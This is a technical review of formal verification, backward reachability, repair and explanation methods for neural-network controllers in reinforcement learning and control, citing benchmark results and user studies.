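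*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), part of a yearly comparison of tools for systems with continuous motion, tests four tools on 12 benchmark problems using the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of alpha-beta-CROWN with Taylor models for the motion, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and more general flat-sided shapes.

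The table gives times in seconds. A number alone means the tool proved the property, "violated" means it found a run that breaks the property, and a dash means it reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller learned from | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Model predictive control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA (cart on a spring) | 4 | Model predictive control | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
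| Unicycle | 4 | Model predictive control | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Another controller | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | Violated, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | Another controller | Undecided | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | Another controller | Violated, 5.6 | Violated, 1.2 | Violated, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | 12 | Another controller | Violated, 6.8 | Violated, 6.1 | Violated, 1.9 | – |
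| Attitude control | 6 | Another controller | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Not stated | 33 | 3,466 | Undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Reinforcement learning | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | Reinforcement learning | 412 | 135 | Undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | Reinforcement learning | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| CartPole | 4 | Not stated | 227, smaller start set | Undecided | – | – |

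All four tools also proved the property for two other TORA controllers. For attitude control, the immrax results table lists a violation, but the text describes a proof.

Many of these controllers were not trained with reinforcement learning. Several learned to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimising over a predicted future. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for docking and navigation. The methods don't depend on how a network was trained, but the results are limited evidence about reinforcement learning policies, which might behave less smoothly.

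The networks are also small, with at most five hidden layers and about 1,000 units. The number of state variables does not predict the difficulty well. Three tools settled the 12-variable airplane problem in seconds, because a single run that violated the property was enough to disprove it. CartPole has only four variables, but its controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and each one can add to the over-approximation. CORA proved the CartPole property only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40 per cent of its original size, which leaves under 3 per cent of the starting set's volume.

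The methods performed very differently on the quadrotor. CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range was 100 times narrower in each of the six variables that vary.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verification to this curved limit. The starting set also leaves little room for error, because at its nearest and fastest corner the spacecraft is moving at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. An enclosure only 2 per cent too large could therefore raise a false alarm. JuliaReach proved the property when it halved the range of starting velocities.

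The navigation results suggest that how a controller is trained can matter more than which tool verifies it. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units and must steer a robot past an obstacle to a goal. The robust controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard controller, and two other tools could verify only the robust one.

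The single pendulum result for immrax differs from the others because immrax models the controller as updating its action continuously, whereas the benchmark specifies an update every 0.05 s. The controller meets the requirement with periodic updates but fails it with continuous ones.

VerticalCAS, the one benchmark with discrete actions, was an easy test of switching between them. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other one and is descending. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for each of the next ten seconds. The tools assumed either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together at each step, rather than considering every acceleration open to the pilot.

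| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Closest-approach acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agreed on the four with middle acceleration. Each took less than half a second. The starting altitudes span only 4 feet, and CROWN-Reach checked that only one advisory was possible at every step, so it never had to follow more than one branch. The violations aren't collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting when the ten seconds end. They therefore don't conflict with the earlier proof, which required vertical separation only at the moment of meeting.

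Progress on these problems has been slow. The previous edition, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), had the same 12 benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. The tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same cases as before, though JuliaReach's time for the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training for smaller reachable sets

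If training affects how easily a tool can verify a policy, training could aim directly for small reachable sets. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that makes this practical. Every step of its calculation is differentiable, so a training algorithm can compute how a small change in the network's weights would alter the size of the enclosure.

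DiffReach uses Taylor models whose polynomials are linear or have a few extra terms. It bounds the network between two parallel lines, such as $u = -0.5x \pm 0.01$, so the network's output is another linear Taylor model. This preserves the link between state and action from one step to the next. The models' fixed size also suits graphics processors, which can handle many sets at once.

During training, Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual loss:

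$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \log(1 + V),$$

where $V$ adds up the widths of the enclosures over all steps and variables, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On a quadrotor and a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, this produced much smaller enclosures with only a slight loss of accuracy. The controllers learned by imitating an existing controller, so the experiments did not test the penalty in reinforcement learning.

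The largest test covered six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps of 0.02 s. The computation took 0.2 seconds, and the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Simulated runs can miss extreme states, so the true ratio may be smaller. The test measured speed and tightness and was not meant to prove a safety property.

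For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume of the simulated set over the original time span, but 18.6 times over a span five times as long. These figures exclude the 42 per cent of runs in which the enclosure grew without limit. Splitting the starting ranges of the three tilt and heading angles into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of excluded runs to 24 per cent.

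Shen and Chou also used DiffReach for planning, penalizing plans whose reachable sets are large or touch an unsafe region. A robot arm replanned about ten times a second with this method. The guarantee applies to the learned model of the motion, so it covers the real arm only if the allowance for disturbances also covers the model's errors. Contact between arm and block makes those errors harder to cover, because small differences in position can lead to very different motion.

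### From reachable sets to a failure rate

A reachability proof covers one set of starting states, but an operator may also want to know how often a robot will fail in use. Dong and colleagues combine the proofs with an operational profile, which describes how often the robot starts in each region. If region $C_i$ has probability $G(C_i)$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the tool proves every run from that region safe and 0 otherwise, then

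$$P(\text{failure}) \leq \sum_i G(C_i)\,(1 - s_i).$$

Suppose 95 per cent of missions start in open water and 4 per cent near a docking cage, and the tool proves both regions safe but cannot prove the remaining 1 per cent safe. The failure rate is then at most 1 per cent, and may be lower because some unproved starts may be safe. The paper calls its version of this sum "reliability", although it measures the probability of failure.

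Dong and colleagues applied the method to an underwater robot that learned to dock by reinforcement learning. They drew a box around each measured starting state, large enough to cover sensor errors, then computed the reachable set. They based their tool on POLAR, an earlier tool that uses Taylor models. POLAR's errors grew so quickly that almost every starting state looked unsafe.

The new version approximates a ReLU unit with a polynomial only when its input could be positive or negative, since the unit is exactly linear otherwise. This gave tighter enclosures and cut the average time per calculation from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds.

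An assessment of 500 starting states, using data from a water tank, then gave a higher estimated failure rate than ordinary simulations. The difference may include both false alarms and real failures that occur only when a sensor is slightly wrong, but the comparison doesn't separate them. Some failures were to be expected, since the policy's training had rewarded fast docking without accounting for safety.

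The overall failure rate is a statistical estimate, even though each successful local check is a proof within the model. If all 500 starts had passed, the $3/n$ rule would put the share of unproved starts below about 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. As with random testing, the estimate depends on future missions starting in the same places as the recorded ones.

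## Computing backward the states that lead to failure

A forward proof covers only the starting states it was given, and a failed proof does not show which of those states cause the problem. Backward reachability analysis starts from a set of interest, such as the unsafe states, and computes all the states from which the closed loop ends in that set. An engineer can compare the result with any set of starting states without repeating the calculation. When the set of interest is the unsafe states, the boundary of the result is the safety frontier, which importance-driven testing finds one state at a time in a finite model.

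### States that may reach a set and states that must

A disturbance such as wind gives one state many possible successors, so "leads to" can mean two things. A state may reach a set if at least one possible run from it ends there, and it must reach the set if every possible run does. Let $\mathrm{next}(x,t)$ be all the states the closed loop can be in $t$ steps after $x$. For a target set $X$,

$$\mathrm{May}_t(X) = \{x : \mathrm{next}(x,t) \cap X \neq \varnothing\}, \qquad \mathrm{Must}_t(X) = \{x : \mathrm{next}(x,t) \subseteq X\}.$$

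Suppose a system moves according to $x' = 0.5x + e$, where the disturbance $e$ can take any value from −0.05 to 0.05, and the target is $[0.4, 0.6]$. The next state lies between $0.5x - 0.05$ and $0.5x + 0.05$. This range overlaps the target if $0.5x$ is between 0.35 and 0.65, so the states that may reach the target are $[0.7, 1.3]$. The range lies inside the target if $0.5x$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the states that must reach it are $[0.9, 1.1]$. Without the disturbance, both sets would be $[0.8, 1.2]$.

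| Steps before the target | May reach it | Must reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 3.9 to 4.1 |

If the target were less than 0.1 wide, no state would be certain to reach it.

When the target is unsafe, the system has to avoid every state that may lead to it. A tool that cannot compute this set exactly needs an over-approximation. Using $[0.65, 1.35]$ would only also rule out some harmless states, but $[0.75, 1.25]$ would leave out 0.72, from which the system can move to 0.41.

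When the target is a goal, the engineer wants the states that must reach it, so the computed set may leave out some of those states but must not include any others. The smaller set $[0.92, 1.08]$ still gives a valid guarantee. The larger set $[0.85, 1.15]$ does not, because it contains 0.86, from which the system can move to 0.38 and miss the goal. Proofs that a system avoids a target therefore use an outer set, which contains all the states that may reach the target, and proofs that a system reaches a target use an inner set, which contains only states that must reach it.

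### Why a network is harder to run backward

A network gives one action for each state, but many states can lead to the same next state. Suppose $x' = x + u$ and the policy is $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Every state $x \ge 0$ then moves to 0, so the set of predecessors of 0 is unbounded.

The policy's action depends on the earlier state, which is the unknown in backward analysis. Forward analysis can bound the actions first and then the motion. Backward analysis has to search for states and actions together, usually over a domain large enough to contain every predecessor. Over such a domain, many ReLU units can be either on or off, and linear bounds on nonlinear dynamics are loose.

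The resulting sets can also have awkward shapes. For the braking car with the 10.5 m threshold, the failing states form stripes, and a single interval around two stripes would include the safe states between them.

### Outer and inner sets in FABRIC

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, present algorithms for both kinds of set and combine them with forward analysis. Their outer-set algorithm, DRiPy, works as follows:

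1. Start with the whole operating domain, the region in which the system should stay.
2. Enclose the curved parts of the motion between piecewise linear bounds over that domain, and write the network as linear constraints with an on/off variable for each ReLU unit that needs one.
3. For each state variable, find the smallest and largest value from which the system could move into the target. These values define a box.
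4. Use the box as the new domain and repeat, until its volume hardly shrinks or the limit on the number of rounds is reached.

The repetition helps because linear bounds fit a curve better over a shorter range. Suppose $x' = x^2$, the target is $[0, 1]$ and the domain is $[0, 4]$. The true set of predecessors is $[0, 1]$. If the lower bound on the curve is its tangent at the middle of the domain, $4x - 4$, the first round gives $[0, 1.25]$. In the second round, the tangent at the middle of this smaller domain gives about $[0, 1.11]$.

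DRiPy can also solve for several steps at once, which avoids replacing the set with a box after every step. In a test on an aircraft attitude problem with six state variables, it computed backward five steps from the unsafe set. For the largest network, the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP returned a box that filled 63 per cent of the operating domain, so it ruled out little. DRiPy's box was almost 3,000 times smaller and took 10 minutes to compute, compared with 38 for HyBReach-MILP. The comparison favours DRiPy somewhat, because Akinwande and colleagues gave the older tool coarser settings on this problem to keep it from running out of time.

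For an inner set, the algorithms choose a candidate box inside the outer set and run forward analysis from it. If the forward enclosure lies wholly inside the target, every state in the box must reach the target. There are three ways to choose the candidate:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the forward check succeeds. In the one-dimensional example, shrinking $[0.7, 1.3]$ to a third of its width gives exactly $[0.9, 1.1]$.
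- CRISP samples states from the outer set, keeps those that are certain to reach the target, and finds a large box within the region they span.
- CLEAN looks for a large box that contains none of the failing samples, which suits sets with holes.

CRISP found the largest inner set in five of the six harder cases, while BURNS, an older method, found no usable set in any of them. BURNS found larger sets than CRISP on TORA, the cart on a spring, but Akinwande and colleagues did not confirm them with a forward check. Inner sets are still slow to compute for six variables. CRISP took about an hour and a half on each attitude network, and SHARP took about five hours.

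### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC splits a run of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the starting states and $B$ backward steps from the target. To prove that the system reaches the goal, it checks that the forward enclosure after $F$ steps lies inside the goal's inner set. To prove that the system avoids the unsafe set, it checks that no forward enclosure intersects that set, and that the last enclosure also doesn't intersect any of the outer sets for up to $B$ steps.

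In the one-dimensional example, a system that starts between 1.95 and 2.05 is between 0.925 and 1.075 one step later. This range lies inside $[0.9, 1.1]$, so the system must be in the target after the second step. A system that starts between 3 and 3.2 is between 1.45 and 1.65 one step later. This range does not overlap $[0.7, 1.3]$, so the system cannot be in the target after the second step.

A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues computed only a few steps backward: 5 of 20 for TORA, 3 of 50 for the Unicycle vehicle model and 2 of 10 for attitude control. The table gives times in seconds for the largest network in each task.

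| Task | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reach goal | FABRIC, avoid unsafe set | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

For the Unicycle, FABRIC was more than seven times as fast as forward-only analysis on each property. But one forward run proves both properties, so it is fairer to compare that run with FABRIC's total of 793 seconds for the two, which makes FABRIC 3.7 times as fast. FABRIC still computed the first 47 steps forward, so the last three steps probably account for most of the forward-only time.

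FABRIC was slower on TORA, where forward analysis was already quick. For attitude control, it saved time on avoidance but lost more on arrival, because each inner set needs repeated forward checks. Verifying both properties would take about twice as long as with forward analysis alone. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and left automating it to future work. Their networks learned to imitate model predictive control, so the experiments did not test FABRIC on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

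An outer set contains only those predecessors that lie in the operating domain, so the domain must be correct. For the Unicycle, the paper's appendix lists a domain with speeds between −1 and 1 but starting speeds of about 1.5, even though the system's definition requires starting states to lie inside the domain.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for each state instead of propagating boxes or other shapes. It needs a function $l(x)$ that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value of a state is the lowest $l$ that occurs before the end time $T$, under the best control $u$ and the worst disturbance $d$:

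$$V(x,t) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \min_{d(\cdot)} \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(x(\tau)).$$

For the braking car, $l$ can be the distance to the obstacle, which becomes negative once the car passes it. At 10 m/s and 10.7 m from the obstacle, the value is 0.7, because a car that brakes immediately stops 0.7 m short. At the same speed and 9 m away, the value is −1, because even a car that brakes immediately would stop 1 m past the obstacle.

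The states with $V \leq 0$ form the backward reachable tube. If the formula uses the best possible control, these states are dead ends, from which no policy can be sure of avoiding failure. To check one fixed policy, an engineer replaces the maximum with the policy's own actions. For the car with the 10.5 m threshold, the value at 10.7 m then falls to −0.3, because the car coasts once more before braking.

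The calculation starts at time $T$, where $V = l$, and works backward. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x, \pi(x), d),\ \ l(x) - V(x,t)\Big\} = 0,$$

where $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes. The term with $\nabla V$ measures how fast the worst disturbance can lower the value. The second part of the equation ensures that the value never exceeds $l$ in the current state.

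A computer usually solves this equation on a grid. With 101 points for each of three variables, it stores about a million values. With 100 points for each of six variables, it would need 4 terabytes at four bytes per value, so this grid, like the others, is practical only for systems with few variables.

### Policies that see the wrong state

The standard method assumes that the controller knows the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) drops this assumption for fixed controllers. In its framework, RoVer-CoRe, the controller receives an estimate $x + e$ of the true state $x$ and responds with $\pi(x + e)$. The calculation treats the error $e$ as a disturbance that takes its worst value within given bounds.

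The worst error is hard to compute exactly when the policy is a neural network. RoVer-CoRe therefore uses alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the actions the network could output for any estimate within the error bounds, then assumes the worst action in that range. The resulting tube may be too large, but it includes every state that could lead to failure.

The first test involved an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and estimates its position and heading from camera images. It had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. The starting state was provably safe with error bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of the errors in a set of test images. When the bounds covered 99.7 per cent, the original controller failed the check, but it passed with other settings of its two parameters.

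The remaining 0.32 per cent can matter over a whole run. If the camera gave ten independent estimates per second, only about 53 per cent of 20-second runs would stay within the bounds. The proof does not cover the other runs. An error outside the bounds need not cause an accident, though, because the proof allows for the worst error within the bounds at every moment.

In a second case, a rover drives in the dark, and its position error grows until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues calculated how long it could safely keep the headlights off. They also took a controller whose outputs they could enumerate exactly and simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found.

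In a separate comparison, NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, produced tubes 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. The ratio grew with the time horizon as over-approximation accumulated. Solving on a grid avoids that accumulation but introduces numerical error. Lin and colleagues do not bound this error, so a state just outside the computed tube has a weaker guarantee than a strict enclosure would provide.

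### Controllers with memory

A recurrent neural network keeps a hidden state from one step to the next, so its action can depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses systems in which recurrent networks with ReLU units represent both the controller and the environment.

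Their method computes all pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ of a starting state and the state that follows from it at step $t$. Restricting $x_1$ to the chosen starting states gives the states they lead to at step $t$, and restricting $x_t$ to the target gives the starting states that lead there. The method stores the pairs as a hybrid zonotope, a zonotope with extra constraints and on/off variables, which can exactly represent a set made of many separate pieces.

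Each ReLU unit that could be on or off adds a binary variable, so the number of possible pieces can double with each one. To limit this, the user sets how many of these units to treat exactly. The method approximates the others by enclosing each in a triangle, starting with the units whose triangles have the smallest area. For inputs between $\alpha < 0$ and $\beta > 0$, the area is $-\alpha\beta/2$. This gives 1.5 for a unit with inputs from −1 to 3 and 0.15 for one with inputs from −0.1 to 3, so the method would approximate the second unit first.

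The main example has two connected carts, with four memory units for the carts' motion and eight for the controller. At the fifth step, nine units could be either on or off, which allows up to 512 combinations. Zhang and Xu computed the exact sets but report no running times, and the example is too small to show whether the method scales. The result applies only to the network that imitates the carts, not to the carts themselves.

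Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for proofs, because the starting set is usually much smaller than the domain that backward analysis has to cover. They recommend backward analysis after a proof fails. Any starting state in the exact backward set of the unsafe states leads to a violation, so simulating the system from that state produces a concrete counterexample.

### From a failed proof to a repair

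An unsafe run shows that something went wrong, but the mistake may lie many steps before the failure. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, which finds decisions that could still have prevented the failure and changes them. It works on policies that divide the state space into cells and take a single action throughout each cell:

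1. Compute the reachable boxes forward, splitting them at cell borders so that each box has one action.
2. If a box's action could lead to an unsafe state or a known dead end, try other actions. An alternative counts only if every box it leads to also has a safe action for as long as required.
3. If no alternative works, go back to the box one step earlier and look for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
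4. Once every failed box has a safe continuation, choose one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, while staying close to the original policy.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Suppose the car with the 10.5 m threshold reaches 10.7 m at 10 m/s. It coasts to 9.7 m, begins to brake and hits the obstacle during its seventeenth braking step. Changing any of those braking decisions would not prevent the collision. ReachECO would have to go back 17 decisions from the one just before impact, to the state at 10.7 m, and replace coasting with braking there.

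To shorten long searches, ReachECO also records the dead ends it finds. In a cruise-control task, this cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of dead ends in advance, ReachECO took 3 seconds.

Any policy that ReachECO returns has passed the forward proof for the model. If ReachECO returns "unknown", a safe repair may still exist, because the enclosures can cause false alarms and the search may try only some of the possible actions. If the search is exhaustive and the solver that combines the repairs does not run out of time, ReachECO finds a repair whenever some choice of one action per cell would pass the forward proof.

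ReachECO repaired all five policies in a larger version of the cruise-control task and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When it had the exact dead ends, ReachECO changed 8 per cent of the cells on average, whereas retraining the policies on their failures changed 97 per cent.

It also proved three policies safe on the spacecraft docking task that the forward tools had left undecided, from a larger starting region and over more than 850 steps. One policy needed no changes, one needed changes to 5 cells, and one needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. These were new policies with one action per cell, so the result does not settle the original benchmark, whose network has no such cells.

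In the third task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original policy had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but its reachable boxes touched an unsafe state at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs rarely visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues say the cells may reflect rare failures that the simulations missed or false alarms from over-approximation.

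### Repaired cells and critical states

The list of repaired cells resembles a list of critical states. ReachECO stops searching backward at the first decision that could still prevent the failure, so its repairs tend to lie close to the dead ends, where the choice of action matters most. In the cruise-control task, most of the changes lay along the border of the dead ends, even when ReachECO had to find the dead ends itself.

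The lists differ because a state can be critical whether or not the policy acts correctly in it. At 10 m/s, none of the braking car's critical states needs a repair with the 12 m threshold, and only those from 10.5 to 11 m need one with the 10.5 m threshold. An engineer who wants to place a better sensor or a human supervisor needs the full list of critical states, since a single wrong action in any of them can cause a crash. The repair list is more useful for correcting the policy because it also gives the new actions.

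A false alarm can add a harmless decision to the repair list. The list can also miss a harmful decision if the analysis covers too narrow a set of starting states. For example, the car with the 10.5 m threshold never crashes at 10 m/s when its starting distance is a whole number of metres and at least 11 m, so an exact analysis of only those starts would find nothing to repair.

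## Explaining decisions with the states that were found

Critical states, failing runs and repair lists can also help people who won't retrain a policy but must decide whether to use it or when to take over from it. Nobody can look at every state, so most explanation methods show a small selection of states and the policy's action in each. Only experiments with people can show whether this helps viewers judge the policy better.

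### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang and colleagues ran two such experiments with participants recruited online. In the first, 72 people looked at situations from Pong and said whether they would take control of the paddle. One group had first read only that the policy wins 95 per cent of its games, while the other five had each seen a hand-made list of critical states. One list was correct, and the other four each had one error: a missing critical state, a wrong action, or a harmless state presented as critical (in a mild and a blatant version).

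Only the wrong action clearly lowered people's trust. The missing state had no significant effect on the ratings, although it implied that the policy would miss certain balls. Viewers can notice a missing state only if they know it should have been on the list. Almost half of the people who saw the correct list still chose to take control in a critical situation similar to one that the policy had just handled well.

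The second experiment used two trained policies that steer a car on a motorway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once in 640 steps, but it also failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people, in three groups, saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states per policy, one saw random states and one watched a minute of driving. To avoid showing ten near-copies, Huang and colleagues sorted the most critical 10 per cent of 10,000 recorded steps into ten clusters and picked the most critical state from each.

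Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also trusted the better policy more, but that difference was not significant.

Seeing critical states helped people tell the two policies apart, but it also made them less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy in the seven critical test situations. This included the worse policy, which fails in at least two of the seven. Participants only answered questions, so the experiment did not test whether they would have taken the wheel in time.

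### Choosing an agent and guessing its goal

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) tested whether short clips help people choose between agents that play a version of Pac-Man. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The algorithm runs 50 games and keeps five clips of 40 steps each, around the states with the largest gap between the best and worst action values. Participants watched clips of two agents and picked one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better one.

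In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with these clips as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent put people off by taking more risks early on.

A second version of the algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already kept, and replaces the kept state only if the new one is more important. This leaves room for less important states that look different. In an experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice, compared with random clips, were 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 3.1 times as high with clips from the original version.

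In the second experiment, people chose better with the original HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out, so they can't tell a good summary from a poor one. Any errors in the agent's own action values also carry over into the selection of clips.

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, select states by a different principle. Their method, Strategic State eXplanation, groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then looks for the states through which it leaves each group. In a grid of four rooms, the groups roughly match the rooms and the selected states are the doors. For a group $\Phi$, the method chooses states $g_1, \dots, g_m$ that maximise

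$$\sum_i C(g_i, \Phi) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} \max\big(\gamma(g_i,g_j),\ \gamma(g_j,g_i)\big).$$

Here $C(g,\Phi)$ counts how many of the most probable paths out of the group pass through $g$, and $\gamma$ measures how likely the policy is to get from one state to another. The second term spreads the selected states out. A door is not necessarily a critical state, since a wrong turn there may add only a step or two.

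Luss and colleagues ran a user study in which participants guessed whether a Pac-Man policy had learned to eat food or to hunt the ghost. They received 37 responses and removed five as probable duplicates. Each participant answered ten questions with selected states as the explanation and ten with a picture of decision-tree rules. Participants guessed correctly more often with the selected states (p = 0.01) and marked fewer than 5 per cent of those explanations as unclear, compared with over 25 per cent of the decision trees. The study had no group that saw random states, so the benefit might come from seeing game boards instead of rules. Guessing a policy's goal is also easier than predicting where it will fail.

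### When the failures lie in another room

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict failures directly. They trained a policy to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. Participants watched ten runs and then answered ten questions about what the policy would do if it started elsewhere.

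One group saw random runs, and another saw runs that contained the policy's lowest-entropy states, which are its critical states by that measure. All of these runs began in the training room, and none passed through the room used in the first test. The third group saw runs in which a separate exploration policy moved the agent to a different part of the grid before the trained policy took over. Frost and colleagues call these counterfactual trajectories.

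In the first task, people had to pick the policy's real behaviour from three videos. In the second, they had to say whether the policy would succeed or fail. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Runs shown | Pick the real behaviour | Predict success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 69% |
| Blind guessing | 33% | 50% |

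On the first task, people who had seen critical states did much worse than chance. They had watched the policy succeed, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeds. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

Counterfactual runs removed this bias, but people's answers were still barely better than chance, even though the runs had shown them the relevant room. Each group had only ten people. On the second task, the differences between groups were not significant, and all three groups may have done worse than if they had always answered "fail". That answer would have been right about 75 per cent of the time if the questions covered the four rooms evenly, because each of the two policies could succeed from only one room.

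### The nearest state that would change the outcome

A counterfactual explanation explains a result by showing the most similar situation with a different result. For example, when the car with the 12 m threshold starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it coasts nine times and brakes at 11 m. The nearest distance at which it would have coasted is 12 m, on the decision boundary. A counterfactual can also explain the outcome of a whole run. The car with the 10.5 m threshold crashes when it starts at 20.7 m, and the nearest starting distances from which it stops in time are just below 20.5 m.

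For an image classifier, the "nearest" counterfactual is usually the one that changes the input least. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this measure does not suit policies, because two states can look almost identical even if no sequence of actions leads from one to the other. She requires a counterfactual to produce the other outcome, to be reachable, recent and plausible, and to lead to its outcome with reasonable certainty despite chance events.

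An explanation that uses an unreachable state shows how the network responds to an input it will never receive, and users can't act on it because they can't bring that state about. *RACCER* (2023) therefore searches through the actions available in the environment instead of altering the state directly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes three versions of this method. Two search forward from the current state, one with a search tree and the other with an evolutionary algorithm. The third, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and changes the actions taken since then.

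In the braking car example, a forward search from 11 m can't find the 12 m state, because the car never moves away from the obstacle. But a search from the start could replace the first three coasting steps with braking. After nine steps the car would then be 12.1 m away at 8.5 m/s, and it would coast.

But this policy would never brake at 20 m, so it could not produce that run. RACCER therefore also scores how likely the path is under the policy. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, the alternative must come from a different starting state or a chance event. For example, a car that started at 21 m would be at 12 m after nine steps and would coast.

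Verification can settle whether a nearer state would change the action and whether a proposed state can occur, which these searches leave open. A proof that the network brakes everywhere between 10 and 12 m would establish that no nearer distance changes the action. A proposed state is impossible if it lies outside an over-approximation of the reachable set. If it lies inside, a single simulated run that reaches it is enough to show that it is possible.

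User studies give favourable but limited evidence for these explanations. In the *RACCER* study, people predicted an agent's behaviour better with RACCER's explanations than with those from GANterfactual-RL, a method that generates counterfactual states from a dataset. Gajcin also tested semifactuals, which show how much a situation could change without changing the outcome. People rated them highly, but the explanations had no significant effect on how well people understood the agent. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people understand an agent. In a simulation of a bike-sharing scheme, both kinds of search performed poorly because there were so many possible actions.

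### Looking inside the network at verified states

Some methods use a model checker to choose the states and then explain what the policy does in them. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) first use the direct method, building the Markov chain that the policy produces and checking it with Storm. They then feed the states relevant to a property into the policy's neural network and calculate the correlation between the activity of every pair of neurons. These correlations become the link weights in a co-activation graph, whose nodes are the neurons. They apply PageRank to this graph, which ranks a neuron highly if its activity correlates with that of other highly ranked neurons.

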